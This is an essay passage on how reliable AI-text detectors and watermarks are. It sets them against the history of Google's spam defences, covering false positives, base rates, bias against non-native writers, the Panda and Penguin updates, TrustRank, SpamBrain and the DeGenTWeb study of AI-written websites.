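As AI use rises from 1% to 30%, the share of flags that are wrong falls from half to about one in 44, but the number of students wrongly flagged falls only from 99 to 70. At 30%, a school could truthfully say that 98% of its flags are right, even though it had wrongly flagged 70 students.

Evasion makes the flags less reliable because it reduces the number of correct flags without reducing the number of innocent students flagged. If the detector catches only 35% of the AI essays, as happened to SynthID-Text after paraphrasing in one test described earlier, the school with 5% AI text gets 175 correct flags and the same 95 wrong ones. More than a third of the flags are now wrong.

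Base rates also change. He and Govindan sampled sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that the share dominated by AI text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. If a detector caught every such site and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about a third of its flags would have been wrong in 2022 and fewer than one in 25 in 2026. A teacher has no such survey of her own class, so she can't do this calculation with any confidence.

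A detector also checks each student's work many times. If the false positive rate is 1%, someone who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 4%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a detector based on style will probably flag the same people repeatedly, so most students have a lower risk and a few have a much higher one.

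With a watermark, the tester can choose the false positive rate. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, an explanation on an Oxford research group's blog, describes the test for SynthID-Text. The key gives every word a 0 or a 1 in each round of the tournament. In human text these numbers average ½, with a standard deviation of

√(1 / (4mn))

for m rounds and n tokens. With 30 rounds and 200 tokens, that is 0.0065. A tester who accepts a 1% false positive rate flags texts that average more than 0.515, and one who wants at most one false positive in 100,000 sets the limit at 0.528.

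A stricter limit on false positives means that the detector misses more AI text. OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of the 200-token AI-written psychology passages it was tested on, at a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores for AI and human text follow bell curves with the same spread, it would catch about 53% at a rate of 0.1%, and only about 14% at one in 100,000.

### Errors that the false positive rate leaves out

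The false positive rate counts purely human texts that a detector flags. People can also come to harm when the detector works properly.

A reader can misinterpret a correct result. In the earlier example of the German press release, the journalist finds Claude's watermark because Claude translated the text, and wrongly concludes that AI wrote it. This mistake could happen even with a test that never flagged human text.

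Someone else can also plant the evidence, which I'll call sabotage. A forger can add a watermark to another person's writing, as researchers have done in experiments, and a competitor can point thousands of spam links at an honest shop's website. The detector is then right that the watermark or the links are there, but the victim had nothing to do with them.

A stricter threshold reduces false positives but does little about misreading, and a competent saboteur can simply plant more evidence.

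### The Florida update of 2003

Google's update of 16 November 2003, nicknamed Florida, caused the first big dispute over harm to honest sites. According to Search Engine Journal, many sites without spam lost their rankings, and people in the trade called them "false positives". The update came just before the Christmas season and, by the same account, put many small retailers out of business. Search Engine Watch (2003), a trade publication, called the outcry from site owners unprecedented. Some owners suspected Google of lowering their rankings to sell more advertising, which Google denied.

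Nobody seems to have made a reliable count of the sites. StepForth's *Google's Florida Update* (2003) put the number that had vanished at hundreds of thousands, if not millions. StepForth was an SEO firm that relied partly on reports from clients, and its own site was affected. The site had ranked between second and sixth for "search engine placement" before it dropped out of the top 1,000. A month after the update, it ranked around 50th.

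In December a senior Google scientist, Craig Nevill-Manning, apologised "for the roller coaster" at a conference and said that Google knew such changes affected people's livelihoods, StepForth reports. Many sites regained their rankings only a few months later, when Google scaled back parts of the update, according to Search Engine Journal. This partial reversal is better evidence of mistakes than the complaints are, since Google had little reason to undo a change that only removed spam.

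Some of the site owners who lost rankings had broken the rules. In *Update Florida*, a forum thread from the week of the update, LaBonne (2003) admits to losing a home page's listing through "lazy keyword stuffing". The business was so small that no listing meant no food, and LaBonne planned to give up the business at New Year if things didn't improve. The search engine was arguably right to penalise the page, but the harm to LaBonne was far out of proportion to the offence.

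Searchers notice little of the harm to honest sites. After an earlier Google update at the end of September 2002, site owners filled the forums with complaints, but no searcher wrote to Search Engine Watch's editor to say that Google had become useless. A search engine that judges an update by user satisfaction can easily overlook this harm, because users don't miss sites they have never heard of.

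### Panda and its losers

Google said that Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, according to *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011). That figure measures the share of searches that changed, so we can't tell from it how many sites lost visitors or how many of those deserved to.

Search Engine Watch's *Google Panda Update Recovery* reports traffic drops of 20 to 80%, mainly at article sites, blogs, online retailers and health sites. In *Google Panda*, Sharp (2013) checked 98 sites from a published list of sites that had lost visibility in search results. Nearly two years later, only seven had fully recovered, and 82 still had less than half of their old visibility. On average, the sites' visibility was 69% below where it had started.

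Sharp runs a company that makes SEO software, and his figures are estimates by another SEO company, Searchmetrics. He doubted that Panda had hit two of the 98 sites at all, and advised readers to treat the data cautiously. A reader poll in February 2012 had similar results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Panda Now A Year Old But Only 13% Fully Recovered* (2012), 29% had partly recovered and 58% had not recovered at all. The respondents were affected site owners who chose to take part, and owners whose sites have not recovered are more likely to respond.

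Search Engine Land's *Google Panda Two Years Later* follows several of the best-known losers, and many were the content farms that Google was aiming at, so their failures to recover should not be read as false positives. Suite101, which published articles by paid contributors, had lost 96% of its visibility. Its new chief executive described what he had taken over as a "made-for-Googlebot content model" (Googlebot is Google's crawler). Yahoo had bought another such site, Associated Content, for about $100 million, and deleted more than 75,000 of its articles after Panda.

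Other cases are harder to judge. Ethan writes in *Getting Un-Panda-lized* that four hours after quitting his job to work on his blog full-time, he learned it had lost 40% of its traffic. He removed pages that might have looked poor and changed the advertisements, but neither helped. The owner of a car-review site worked full-time for nearly two years to recover, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *20 Months Later A Panda Victim Continues To Fail* (2012). He conceded that the writing was uneven and that some reviews were very short.

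He wasn't a spammer, but he may not have been a false positive either, because Panda was meant to demote poor pages as well as dishonest ones. No independent reviewer judged a random sample of the sites Panda demoted, so nobody outside Google can say what share of them were good.

### Hostile links and the disavow tool

In April 2012, Google's Penguin update began demoting sites with many suspicious links. This created a problem that Panda didn't have, because site owners don't control who links to them. A competitor could buy spam links to a site in the hope that Google would blame the owner for them. The SEO trade calls this negative SEO.

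In October 2012 Google introduced a tool for disavowing links. A site's owner uploads a list of pages or whole domains, and Google ignores their links when it assesses the site. This helps victims of sabotage as well as people who paid for spam links and regretted it. But it leaves victims to find the harmful links themselves and disavow them without losing the good ones that keep their sites in the results.

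He also had to wait for Google to update Penguin, which it did only now and then. An update in May 2013 affected 2.3% of English-language queries, according to Wordtracker. No update came between October 2014 and September 2016, so an owner who cleaned up just after the October 2014 update could wait almost two years to see any benefit. From 2016 Google mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to, which made this kind of sabotage much less useful.

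It isn't clear how often sabotage succeeded. Gary Illyes, who works on search at Google, has said he looked at hundreds of supposed cases and that hostile links were never the cause. Google has an interest in saying so, but site owners have an interest in blaming a rival for links they bought themselves. I'd guess that successful attacks were rare and that honest owners lost more time to the fear of attacks than to the attacks themselves.

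### Independent publishers after September 2023

An update to Google's "helpful content" system in September 2023 hurt many small publishers. HouseFresh, which tests air purifiers, said its visitors from Google fell from about 4,000 a day to 200 by the following spring. The site published photographs and measurements from its tests, so it is hard to class it with the mass-produced material Google wanted to remove.

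Google accepted that something had gone wrong for at least some of these sites. It said its August 2024 core update took account of creators' feedback and was meant to surface more good small and independent sites. In October it invited about 20 publishers to its headquarters. Several reported afterwards that Google staff had found nothing wrong with their sites but couldn't promise the traffic would return.

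We can't estimate an error rate from this small, hand-picked group, but it does show how long a mistake can last. A year after the update, publishers Google had no complaint about were still waiting, and nobody could tell them what to change.

### When the regulator disagrees about what spam is

In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse", and it widened the policy that November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). The policy covers pages that a third party places on a trusted site to benefit from that site's ranking. A typical example is a coupon section on a newspaper's website.

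Publishers complained that they needed the income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law regulating very large online companies. The Commission was concerned that Google's policy affected a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). Opening the inquiry was not a finding of wrongdoing (SBC News, 2025). The Commission hoped to finish within 12 months and asked media companies for evidence of lost traffic and revenue, so the reports of losses it received also came from affected parties.

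Google offered changes in May 2026, and according to The Next Web (2026), the Commission then had to test them with publishers. On 28 August Google conceded the main point. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) states that from 30 August, penalties under this policy no longer affect search results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it has to rank on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that a page can now rank for users in Berlin while being missing from results in Boston.

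A Commission spokesman welcomed the end of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission said it would monitor how Google applies the new approach. Google still defends the old policy and keeps it outside the EU.

Google's staff had found the kind of page they were looking for, such as a coupon section, but the Commission considered such a section a legitimate business. The dispute was therefore about the rule rather than the accuracy of detection. Universities and newspapers will have similar disputes about AI text if they don't first decide whether a paragraph that AI translated or corrected counts as AI text.

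### What a site owner can appeal

When Google penalises a site by hand, it notifies the owner through Search Console, its free service for site owners. The owner can fix the problem, or argue that there wasn't one, and file a reconsideration request. This can take several attempts. Rijo notes that under the site reputation policy, hiding the offending pages from the search engine with a "noindex" tag isn't enough.

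Most of the harm described above came from software, and a reconsideration request doesn't help with that. The owner of the technology blog Digital Inspiration filed one after Panda, thinking that Google had penalised his site by mistake. In *Site Traffic Improves Two Weeks After Google's Panda Update*, he writes that he gradually realised it might not help, because nobody had singled out his site. An owner in that position gets no notice or stated reason and has no decision to appeal, so he can only change his pages and wait.

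Even when a site can request reconsideration, Google reviews its own decision. Under the August 2026 change, eligible sites can take a dispute about the site reputation policy to mediation after a reconsideration request. The change covers only that policy, and it came only after intervention by a regulator that can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias in AI text detectors is the 2023 paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 human essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. About a fifth of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and nearly every essay was flagged by at least one. The same detectors made very few mistakes on essays by American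 eighth-graders.

The likely reason is that many of these detectors measured surprise, described earlier. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which a language model can easily predict. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays richer vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%, so students could reduce their risk of a false accusation by having a chatbot revise their work.

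Those were detectors from early 2023, and 91 essays is a small sample. Later results are mostly better:

- Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays by non-native students, before and after correction of the grammar, and it was equally accurate on both versions.
- Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the company behind TOEFL, trained detectors on essays from a large graduate admissions test in 2024. They found very high accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers.
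- Pratama found in 2025 that GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT still did worse by non-native authors and some academic disciplines when judging abstracts of research papers, including abstracts that AI had only polished.

The 61% figure therefore no longer describes good detectors, though people still quote it as if it did. Bias is avoidable, but a school can't assume that the product it bought is free of it. An overall false positive rate of 0.5% could mean 0.5% for every student, or 0.1% for nine-tenths of them and 4.1% for the rest.

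Some writers other than non-native speakers also face an unusual risk of false positives. He and Govindan found that their system, which uses Binoculars, mistook a website containing the Bible for an AI-written one. The Bible appears so often in training data that language models can easily predict each next word. People who write in the set phrases of law, liturgy or official letters may have a milder version of the same problem.

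### Withdrawn detectors and better ones

OpenAI released a post-hoc detector in January 2023. The company reported that it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 10% of the texts it checked were AI-written, about three-quarters of its flags would have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July, citing "its low rate of accuracy", as quoted by Information Age.

In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software to schools. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so it calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector identified AI writing.

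Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, after it had seen the consequences. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about nine-tenths of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and some students waited months to clear their names. A dismissed case isn't necessarily a false positive, because the evidence against a guilty student may also be too weak, but the students still had to go through the investigation.

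By then much better detectors existed, including Pangram, which did well in Jabarian and Imas's August 2025 test. Users of cheaper tools still face a harder choice between false positives and missed AI text. In tests cited by He and Govindan, lowering Binoculars' false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27% in one collection and from 33% to 42% in another. The two researchers lowered their own error rates by judging whole websites, which a teacher with one essay can't do.

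He and Govindan also warn in 2026 that inexpensive open-source detectors miss text from the newest models. They put the cost of a commercial detector that catches it at more than 300 times as much for their study, so a school with little money is more likely to use a detector that makes mistakes. We also can't be certain from Pangram's 2025 results how it classifies human writing after a year of retraining on newer models, since a detector that learns subtler signs of AI text could start to find them in people's work.

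### Human text with Claude's watermark

A watermark test should treat non-native writers fairly, because human text has no connection with the key, however simple the English. According to United Nations University, a person would have to reproduce a fairly specific statistical pattern by accident to be flagged, and writing in the style of an AI model isn't enough to do that.

But the bias can return if people misread the results, because those who find it hard to write in English have more reason to ask Claude to translate or improve their work. OpenAI had the same worry about its own watermark in 2024. According to The Decoder (2024), it also pointed out that even a low false positive rate leads to many wrong flags if people test enough text.

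According to Anthropic, summaries and converted files can carry the watermark even if the ideas, text or data came from somewhere else. A detected mark is "not fully conclusive" about where a text came from. Somebody may also have added to or cut the text after Claude worked on it.

The table shows how long a continuous passage rewritten by Claude must be to give a human text an even chance of being flagged, at a 1% false positive rate. Anthropic hasn't published the strength of its watermark, so the table uses the green list from earlier as a rough guide. It again assumes that Claude's tokens are green 65% of the time and human tokens 50%.

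| Length of the whole text | Words Claude rewrote | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 words | About 165 | 27% |
| 2,400 words | About 330 | 14% |
| 15,000 words | About 820 | 5% |

In a 15,000-word dissertation, an abstract and a couple of paragraphs rewritten by Claude could be enough to trigger a flag. The test is more sensitive on longer texts, so a smaller share of AI writing can trigger it. A tester who gets only a yes or a no can't tell this dissertation from one that Claude wrote entirely.

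Post-hoc detectors may sometimes be able to tell human writing polished by AI from text that AI wrote, which Anthropic says its watermark can't do. He and Govindan had language models rewrite pages from 328 human-written websites, to imitate people who write a draft and then polish it with AI. Their system mistook only one to three of these sites for AI-written ones. That result depends on having 15 pages per site, so it doesn't carry over to a single essay.

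The simplest remedy is to report the result accurately. "Claude probably processed some of this text" is a fair description of a flag, and it leaves open who wrote the essay. A school that allows translation but not ghostwriting can't enforce its rule with the watermark alone.

### What error rate each use can bear

A wrong flag does more harm in some places than in others. Let L be the harm of acting on a wrong flag, divided by the benefit of acting on a correct one. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if

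f < d × b / (L × (1 − b))

With perfect detection and 5% AI text, the limits are as follows.

| L | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.053% (about 1 in 1,900) |

An AI company that filters its training data could reasonably set L at 1 or less. If it throws out some human text by mistake, it can usually find more, and the writer will never know. The main danger is that the errors are concentrated in one kind of writing, such as scripture or simple English, and the next model is trained on less of it.

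For search, L depends on the action. A page that drops from third place to sixth loses some visits and may get them back at the next update. If a site disappears altogether, its owner can lose the business, as the Florida and Panda cases show. A search engine should therefore require much better evidence to remove a site than to move it down slightly. Unlike a school, it can correct a mistake for thousands of sites at once, as Google did in the months after Florida.

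A student judged dishonest can lose her degree and, if she is a foreign student, perhaps her visa. An old legal maxim says it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That would make a wrongful finding ten times as bad as a missed cheat (L = 10), and the tolerable false positive rate would be about 0.5%. Pangram was the only detector in the 2025 test that met that standard reliably. If evasion cuts the detection rate to 35%, the limit falls to about 0.18%. For anyone who thinks a wrongful finding is a hundred times as bad as a missed cheat, the limit is a tenth of that.

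Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so guilt only has to be more likely than not. In the school with 5% AI text and a 1% false positive rate, a flagged essay has an 84% chance of being AI text. That easily meets the standard, even though about one in six of the students found guilty would be innocent.

A flag is easier to justify as a reason to ask for more evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school asks each flagged student for earlier drafts, and that 80% of those who used AI can't produce any, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Then about 98% of the flagged students without drafts used AI, compared with about 54% of those with drafts. The request takes an innocent student an afternoon at most, so L is small and an error rate of 1% is tolerable.

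Even at 98%, nine or ten of the about 410 students without drafts are innocent. They threw their notes away or wrote the essay in one night. The school should at least hear them before it decides, and let them have the text retested by someone who doesn't work for the school.

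## Which defences lasted and which were abandoned

Search engines have kept some defences for a decade or more and dropped others. The table lists the main ones by date.

| Defence | Date | What it relied on | How people attacked it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords meta tag | 1990s | Site owners describing their own pages honestly | Irrelevant words that visitors never saw | Google ignores it |
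| Human review | Early years of search | A person's judgement of a site | More spam than anyone could read | In use for doubtful cases |
| TrustRank | 2004 | Links from hand-checked sites | Planted links, decoy pages, hacking | Researchers still build on it |
| Nofollow label | 2005 | Site owners marking links they don't vouch for | Spammers posted links anyway, and link sellers left the label off | A hint since 2019 |
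| Authorship markup | 2011 | Authors connecting articles to a profile | Hardly at all, since most authors ignored it | Dropped in 2014 |
| Penguin | 2012 | Signs of suspicious links | Spam links aimed at rivals | In use, but ignores bad links instead of punishing sites |
| SpamBrain | 2018 | Many signals and frequent retraining | New kinds of spam, including bulk AI text | In use |
| Scaled content abuse rule | 2024 | What pages are for and whether they help anyone | Pages made to look useful | In use |

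### Labels that site owners filled in

The keywords meta tag was a list of words in a page's code that described the page to search engines. Visitors didn't see it, so an owner could put anything in it. In Google's (2009) example, Bob copies the keywords of his rival Alice and adds her company's name to his own list. Google said it had ignored the tag for years because of such abuse. It still sometimes showed the description meta tag under a search result but didn't use it in ranking, so an owner gained much less by lying there.

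The nofollow label was a response to comment spam, in which people post comments on blogs to get links to their own sites. *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced that links with the label would earn no credit in Google's search rankings. Anil Dash at the blogging company Six Apart told eWeek that link spam had an economy behind it, and that the label should remove the main incentive for it.

Comment spam continued despite the nofollow label. Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog for website owners because most were off-topic or spam, according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*. Software can post comments for almost nothing, so spammers have little reason to check whether a blog uses the label, and a few readers may click the link anyway. The label probably protected Google's rankings more than it protected blogs.

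In September 2019 Google began to treat the nofollow label as a hint that it may disregard. Google (2019) explained that ignoring labelled links entirely had thrown away useful information, including patterns that help it recognise unnatural linking. In most cases it still gives such links no credit. The label works reasonably well on blog comments because the blog's owner applies it and has no reason to help the spammer. It is less reliable for paid links because it depends on the seller's honesty.

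Authorship markup was the closest thing web search had to a provenance label for text. In *Authorship markup and web search*, Hansson (2011) invited websites to add code linking each article to a page about its author. Google said it was looking at ways to use this markup in ranking. Authors could then link their articles to a profile on Google+, Google's social network, and their photograph might appear beside the articles in search results.

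Google ended the programme in 2014, after three years. *It's Over* (Traphagen, 2014) reports that Google spokesman John Mueller said few people used the markup and searchers got little value from it. A study in the same article sampled 500 authors at 150 major media sites. Nearly half had no Google+ profile, and only 30% had a profile that linked to the site they wrote for. Of 20 sites examined in detail, 13 had tried to add the markup, and 10 of those had made mistakes.

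Google tried to fill gaps in its authorship information by guessing who had written an article. It once named Truman Capote as the author of a *New York Times* article 28 years after his death. WP Tavern's *Google Authorship is Officially Dead, WordPress Authorship Plugins are Now Obsolete* reports that showing authors' photographs made no significant difference to what people clicked on, and that Mueller said the information could even distract them. By 2016 Google had other ways to tell who had written an article, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2016).

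Most honest publishers didn't add authorship markup or added it incorrectly, even though it could get them a photograph in the search results. This seems to have had more to do with the end of the markup than spammers did. Even if every publisher had used it correctly, it would have shown only who put their name to an article, not whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Trust spread from vetted sites

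PageRank gives every page a small starting score, which is why link farms can inflate it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving a starting score only to sites that a person had checked. Trust then spreads along links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones:

t(A) = 0.85 × (t(T1)/C(T1) + … + t(Tn)/C(Tn)) + 0.15 × s(A)

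T1 to Tn are the sites that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on site T. s(A) is 1 divided by the number of vetted sites if A is one of them, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier link farm example, a shop with 100 farm pages reached a PageRank of 46.5 without a link from anyone else. Its TrustRank would be 0. If an outside link gave the shop trust of x, the shop and its farm could still pass that trust back and forth. The shop's TrustRank, t, would then be t = x + 0.7225t, or about 3.6x. A farm of 1,000 pages would also give the shop only 3.6x, though it would give it about ten times the PageRank that the smaller farm does.

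The researchers tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They checked 1,250 candidates by hand and kept 178 as trusted starting points, each with an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university, government body or company. They then sorted all the sites into 20 groups from the highest score to the lowest, and checked a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, but the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none.

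That is a very good result, though one of the researchers judged the sites himself, and spammers had not yet had a chance to react. Gyöngyi and colleagues foresaw that spammers could post links on unmoderated message boards. They could also build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages with hidden links to their spam, and wait for good sites to link to it. Spammers can also hack good sites, and the American university sites that redirected people to pharmacies from 2010 are the kind TrustRank would score highly.

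The method also disadvantages honest new sites. About 43% of the sites in the AltaVista data had no incoming links, so their trust score was 0 unless someone had vetted them.

Search engines don't publish enough about their ranking to show whether any of them uses TrustRank today, but researchers have kept extending it. Anti-TrustRank starts from known bad sites and follows links backwards to find the sites that promote them. In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) simulated removing link-scheme sites from a map of 93.9 million domains. The PageRank of unreliable news sites fell by 10% and that of reliable ones by 2%.

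### Ignoring bad links

In 2016, Google changed Penguin to reduce the effect of spam instead of lowering a whole site's ranking (Illyes, 2016, *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese edition of Google's announcement). The change discouraged sabotage. It also made Google's mistakes less harmful, because a site loses only the value of one link if Google wrongly ignores that link.

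The disadvantage is that ignoring bought links deters buyers less than penalising them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a link costs $50 and brings in $80 if Google counts it. If Google only ignores the links it detects, buying links is profitable until it detects more than 37.5% of them. If each detected link also brings a $500 penalty, buying stops being profitable at about 5%. Google therefore needs a much better detector to deter buyers by ignoring links alone. In December 2022 it started using SpamBrain to ignore bought links, targeting both sites that buy them and sites that exist to pass them on (Google (2022)).

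Something similar could work for AI text. An online shop could leave suspected AI reviews out of a product's average rating without accusing anyone. People who post fake reviews in bulk would then be paying for reviews that had no effect. An honest customer who had an AI translate her review would lose only a little influence over the rating, though she might never find out that her review had been left out.

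### Many weak signals and constant retraining

*Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) reports that internal Google documents leaked in 2024 list a SpamBrain score from 0 to 1 for each page, and separate scores for hosts and domains. SpamBrain, a machine-learning system, can reject a page when Google first visits it, before indexing it.

A detector that combines many clues can be much more accurate than one that relies on a single clue. Suppose there are 20 independent clues, each present on 60% of spam pages and 20% of honest ones. A detector that used one clue would catch 60% of spam and wrongly flag 20% of honest pages. A detector that flagged pages with at least nine of the 20 clues would catch 94% and wrongly flag 1%.

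The combination is also harder to defeat. If spammers learn to avoid five of the clues completely, the detector still catches 61% of their pages. If the search engine then retrains the detector to ignore those five clues and flag pages with at least eight of the remaining 15, it catches 79% of spam pages and wrongly flags only 0.4% of legitimate ones. Real clues overlap, so the gains are smaller in practice. But without retraining, each clue that spammers learned to avoid would permanently lower the detection rate.

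Google has kept retraining its spam defences. Its August 2026 update rolled out in less than three days (Google, *August 2026 spam update*, 2026). Montti says it mainly caught mass-produced AI content, according to outside reports rather than Google (*Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, 2026). The next update, which began on 24 September, was aimed only at spam sites, but Schwartz warned that honest sites might suffer too (*Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026).

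Google's figures for SpamBrain are hard to interpret, because the system may have become much better or there may have been much more spam to find. Google (2022) says that SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and Google (2023) reports another fivefold increase for 2022. Together that is a nearly thirtyfold increase in two years, yet both reports describe search as more than 99% free of spam.

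A search engine has to pay people to decide which pages are spam, but the maker of an AI text detector can generate its own examples of AI text on the day a new model comes out. Reliable examples of recent human writing are harder to collect, since the company can't be sure that the writers didn't use AI.

### Human review and rules about conduct

Google says its systems find 40 billion spammy pages a day. If the software referred only one in a million to a person, and each review took five minutes, Google would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Reviewers therefore deal mainly with sites that the software can't classify confidently. Rijo reports that Pedro Dias, the former member of Google's spam team, said reviewers look for little effort combined with a strong push to make money.

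A reviewer can judge those things by looking at the site. But reading a text is a poor way to judge whether AI wrote it, according to research that He and Govindan cite, so human review of AI text works best when the reviewer can get other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the writer. Such a check would catch a student who can't explain her own essay, but it would also take up honest students' time, and some of them are nervous in interviews.

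Google made a similar choice in March 2024, when it replaced its rule against automatically generated content with a rule against scaled content abuse that applies regardless of how the content was produced. It made the change because it could no longer always tell whether automation alone had produced a poor page, according to its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024).

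Google enforced its policies by hand as well as with software. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* reports widespread manual penalties for sites with too much AI-generated and low-grade content. Google's guidance for site owners still describes generative AI as useful for research and for structuring original content.

Other organisations can write rules of this kind. A scientific journal can reject any paper with invented references, which stops careless authors with almost no burden on careful ones. A review site can limit how many reviews one account may post, which mainly stops people who post in bulk but also gets in the way of honest enthusiasts. Neither rule would catch a student who hands in one competent AI-written essay.

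### Whether survival proves that a defence works

The labels that Google abandoned or weakened depended on site owners to describe their own pages or links. The defences it kept mostly rely on evidence Google can collect and reinterpret without site owners' help. Spammers can add any keyword to a page in seconds, but they need time or money to get links from reputable sites or make pages that people find useful.

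But a defence can last without being very effective, because a company keeps a filter as long as it seems worth running. Google made Panda part of its core ranking systems, although spam in its results for drug searches had increased within months of Panda's launch. Google dropped authorship markup even though nobody had beaten it.

The name of a defence can outlast the defence itself. Penguin now ignores links that it would have punished in 2012. The 2018 version of SpamBrain would probably miss much of today's spam, but Google has remained willing to fund new versions.

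That willingness may be weakening. An article in Search Engine Journal argues that Google is losing to AI-written spam and abuse of expired domains, partly because it spends so much on AI search that it underinvests in fighting spam. Google could settle the question by switching SpamBrain off for a random sample of searches and having independent reviewers count the spam with and without it, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

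### DeGenTWeb and whole websites

DeGenTWeb, by He and Govindan, applies some of the same ideas to AI text. It starts with Binoculars, a free detector that is often wrong about a single page, and uses it to judge 15 pages from each website together.

Their software removes menus, footers and other repeated text, then discards pages that have fewer than 200 tokens of English, aren't really prose, or mostly duplicate others on the site. Binoculars scores each remaining page. The software summarises the 15 scores in nine numbers, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and a simple classifier uses them to classify the site as mostly AI text or not.

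The researchers tested the system on sites whose origin they knew. They used 10,000 sites archived in October 2014, long before ChatGPT, as examples of human writing. To create the AI examples, they took 1,172 sites from the same archive and had eight language models replace the main text. They repeated the test 30 times with different random halves of the data. In nine trials out of ten, the system wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of AI ones. It missed slightly more of the sites made with commercial website builders, 2.2% for Wix and 2.6% for B12.

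Using several pages per site made the system much more accurate. With only one page per site, it missed 15.2% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of human ones. Filtering the pages helped about as much. Without most of the filters, the system missed 13.7% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 1.7% of human ones.

The researchers then classified 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. The share made up mostly of AI text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to a peak of 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% in 2026. The researchers suspect that the decline came from newer models whose text Binoculars misses. The 2026 figure is also less certain because it covers only 2,839 sites.

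Of 10,000 how-to searches run on Bing in 2025, 44% returned at least one top-ten result from a site made up mostly of AI text. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11, so Bing doesn't seem to have demoted them much. Bing may have been judging pages by usefulness instead of origin, or it may have failed to recognise poor pages.

Many of the AI sites appeared to be businesses that depended on one-off visits. In the Common Crawl sample, 80% of them had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. The AI sites were less likely to use newsletter tools, and 3.1% asked for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of the others. Some used old domains, such as CGS.org, which once belonged to a non-profit centre for the study of government and later carried generic articles on topics from the weather to tattoos.

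Some of the sites also shared owners. The 18 sites in the largest group had more than 290,000 posts in total and were all paid through one Google advertising account. Closing that account would have cut off the advertising income of all 18 at once, much like the action against affiliate accounts and banks described earlier. Another group of 32 near-identical sites carried no advertisements but used AI text to cheaply run an old kind of link farm, which linked to sites in a Russian network that sells links.

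DeGenTWeb's main weakness appeared in September 2026, after Wix overhauled its website builder. The system recognised none of 67 new Wix sites as AI-written, and it missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other new models. Nobody had tried to evade the system, which the researchers had developed in mid-2025. Its detector became outdated in little more than a year because the models changed.

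After Pangram replaced Binoculars, the system recognised all 67 sites. In a separate test, Pangram also classified all 1,320 individual pages correctly, but that test cost about $100, or nearly 8 cents a page. At that price, checking 40 billion pages a day would cost Google about $3 billion a day, so a search engine would need a much cheaper detector of its own.

DeGenTWeb is best suited to stopping people who fill whole websites with AI text. It does little harm to honest owners, wrongly flagging about 120 of every 100,000 human-written sites, as long as a flag leads to a closer look and not immediate removal. But it can't judge sites with fewer than 15 suitable pages, and only 9% of the sampled Common Crawl sites had that many. A content farm's owner who knew the rule could spread articles over more domains with 14 pages each. Each extra domain would cost a few dollars, which matters when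 a page earns about a dollar a month.

### Signatures and editorial responsibility

Writers could also sign their work with a secret key, so that someone hiding AI use would have to obtain a signature rather than remove a watermark. A newspaper or university could vouch for its writers' keys, spreading trust as TrustRank does.

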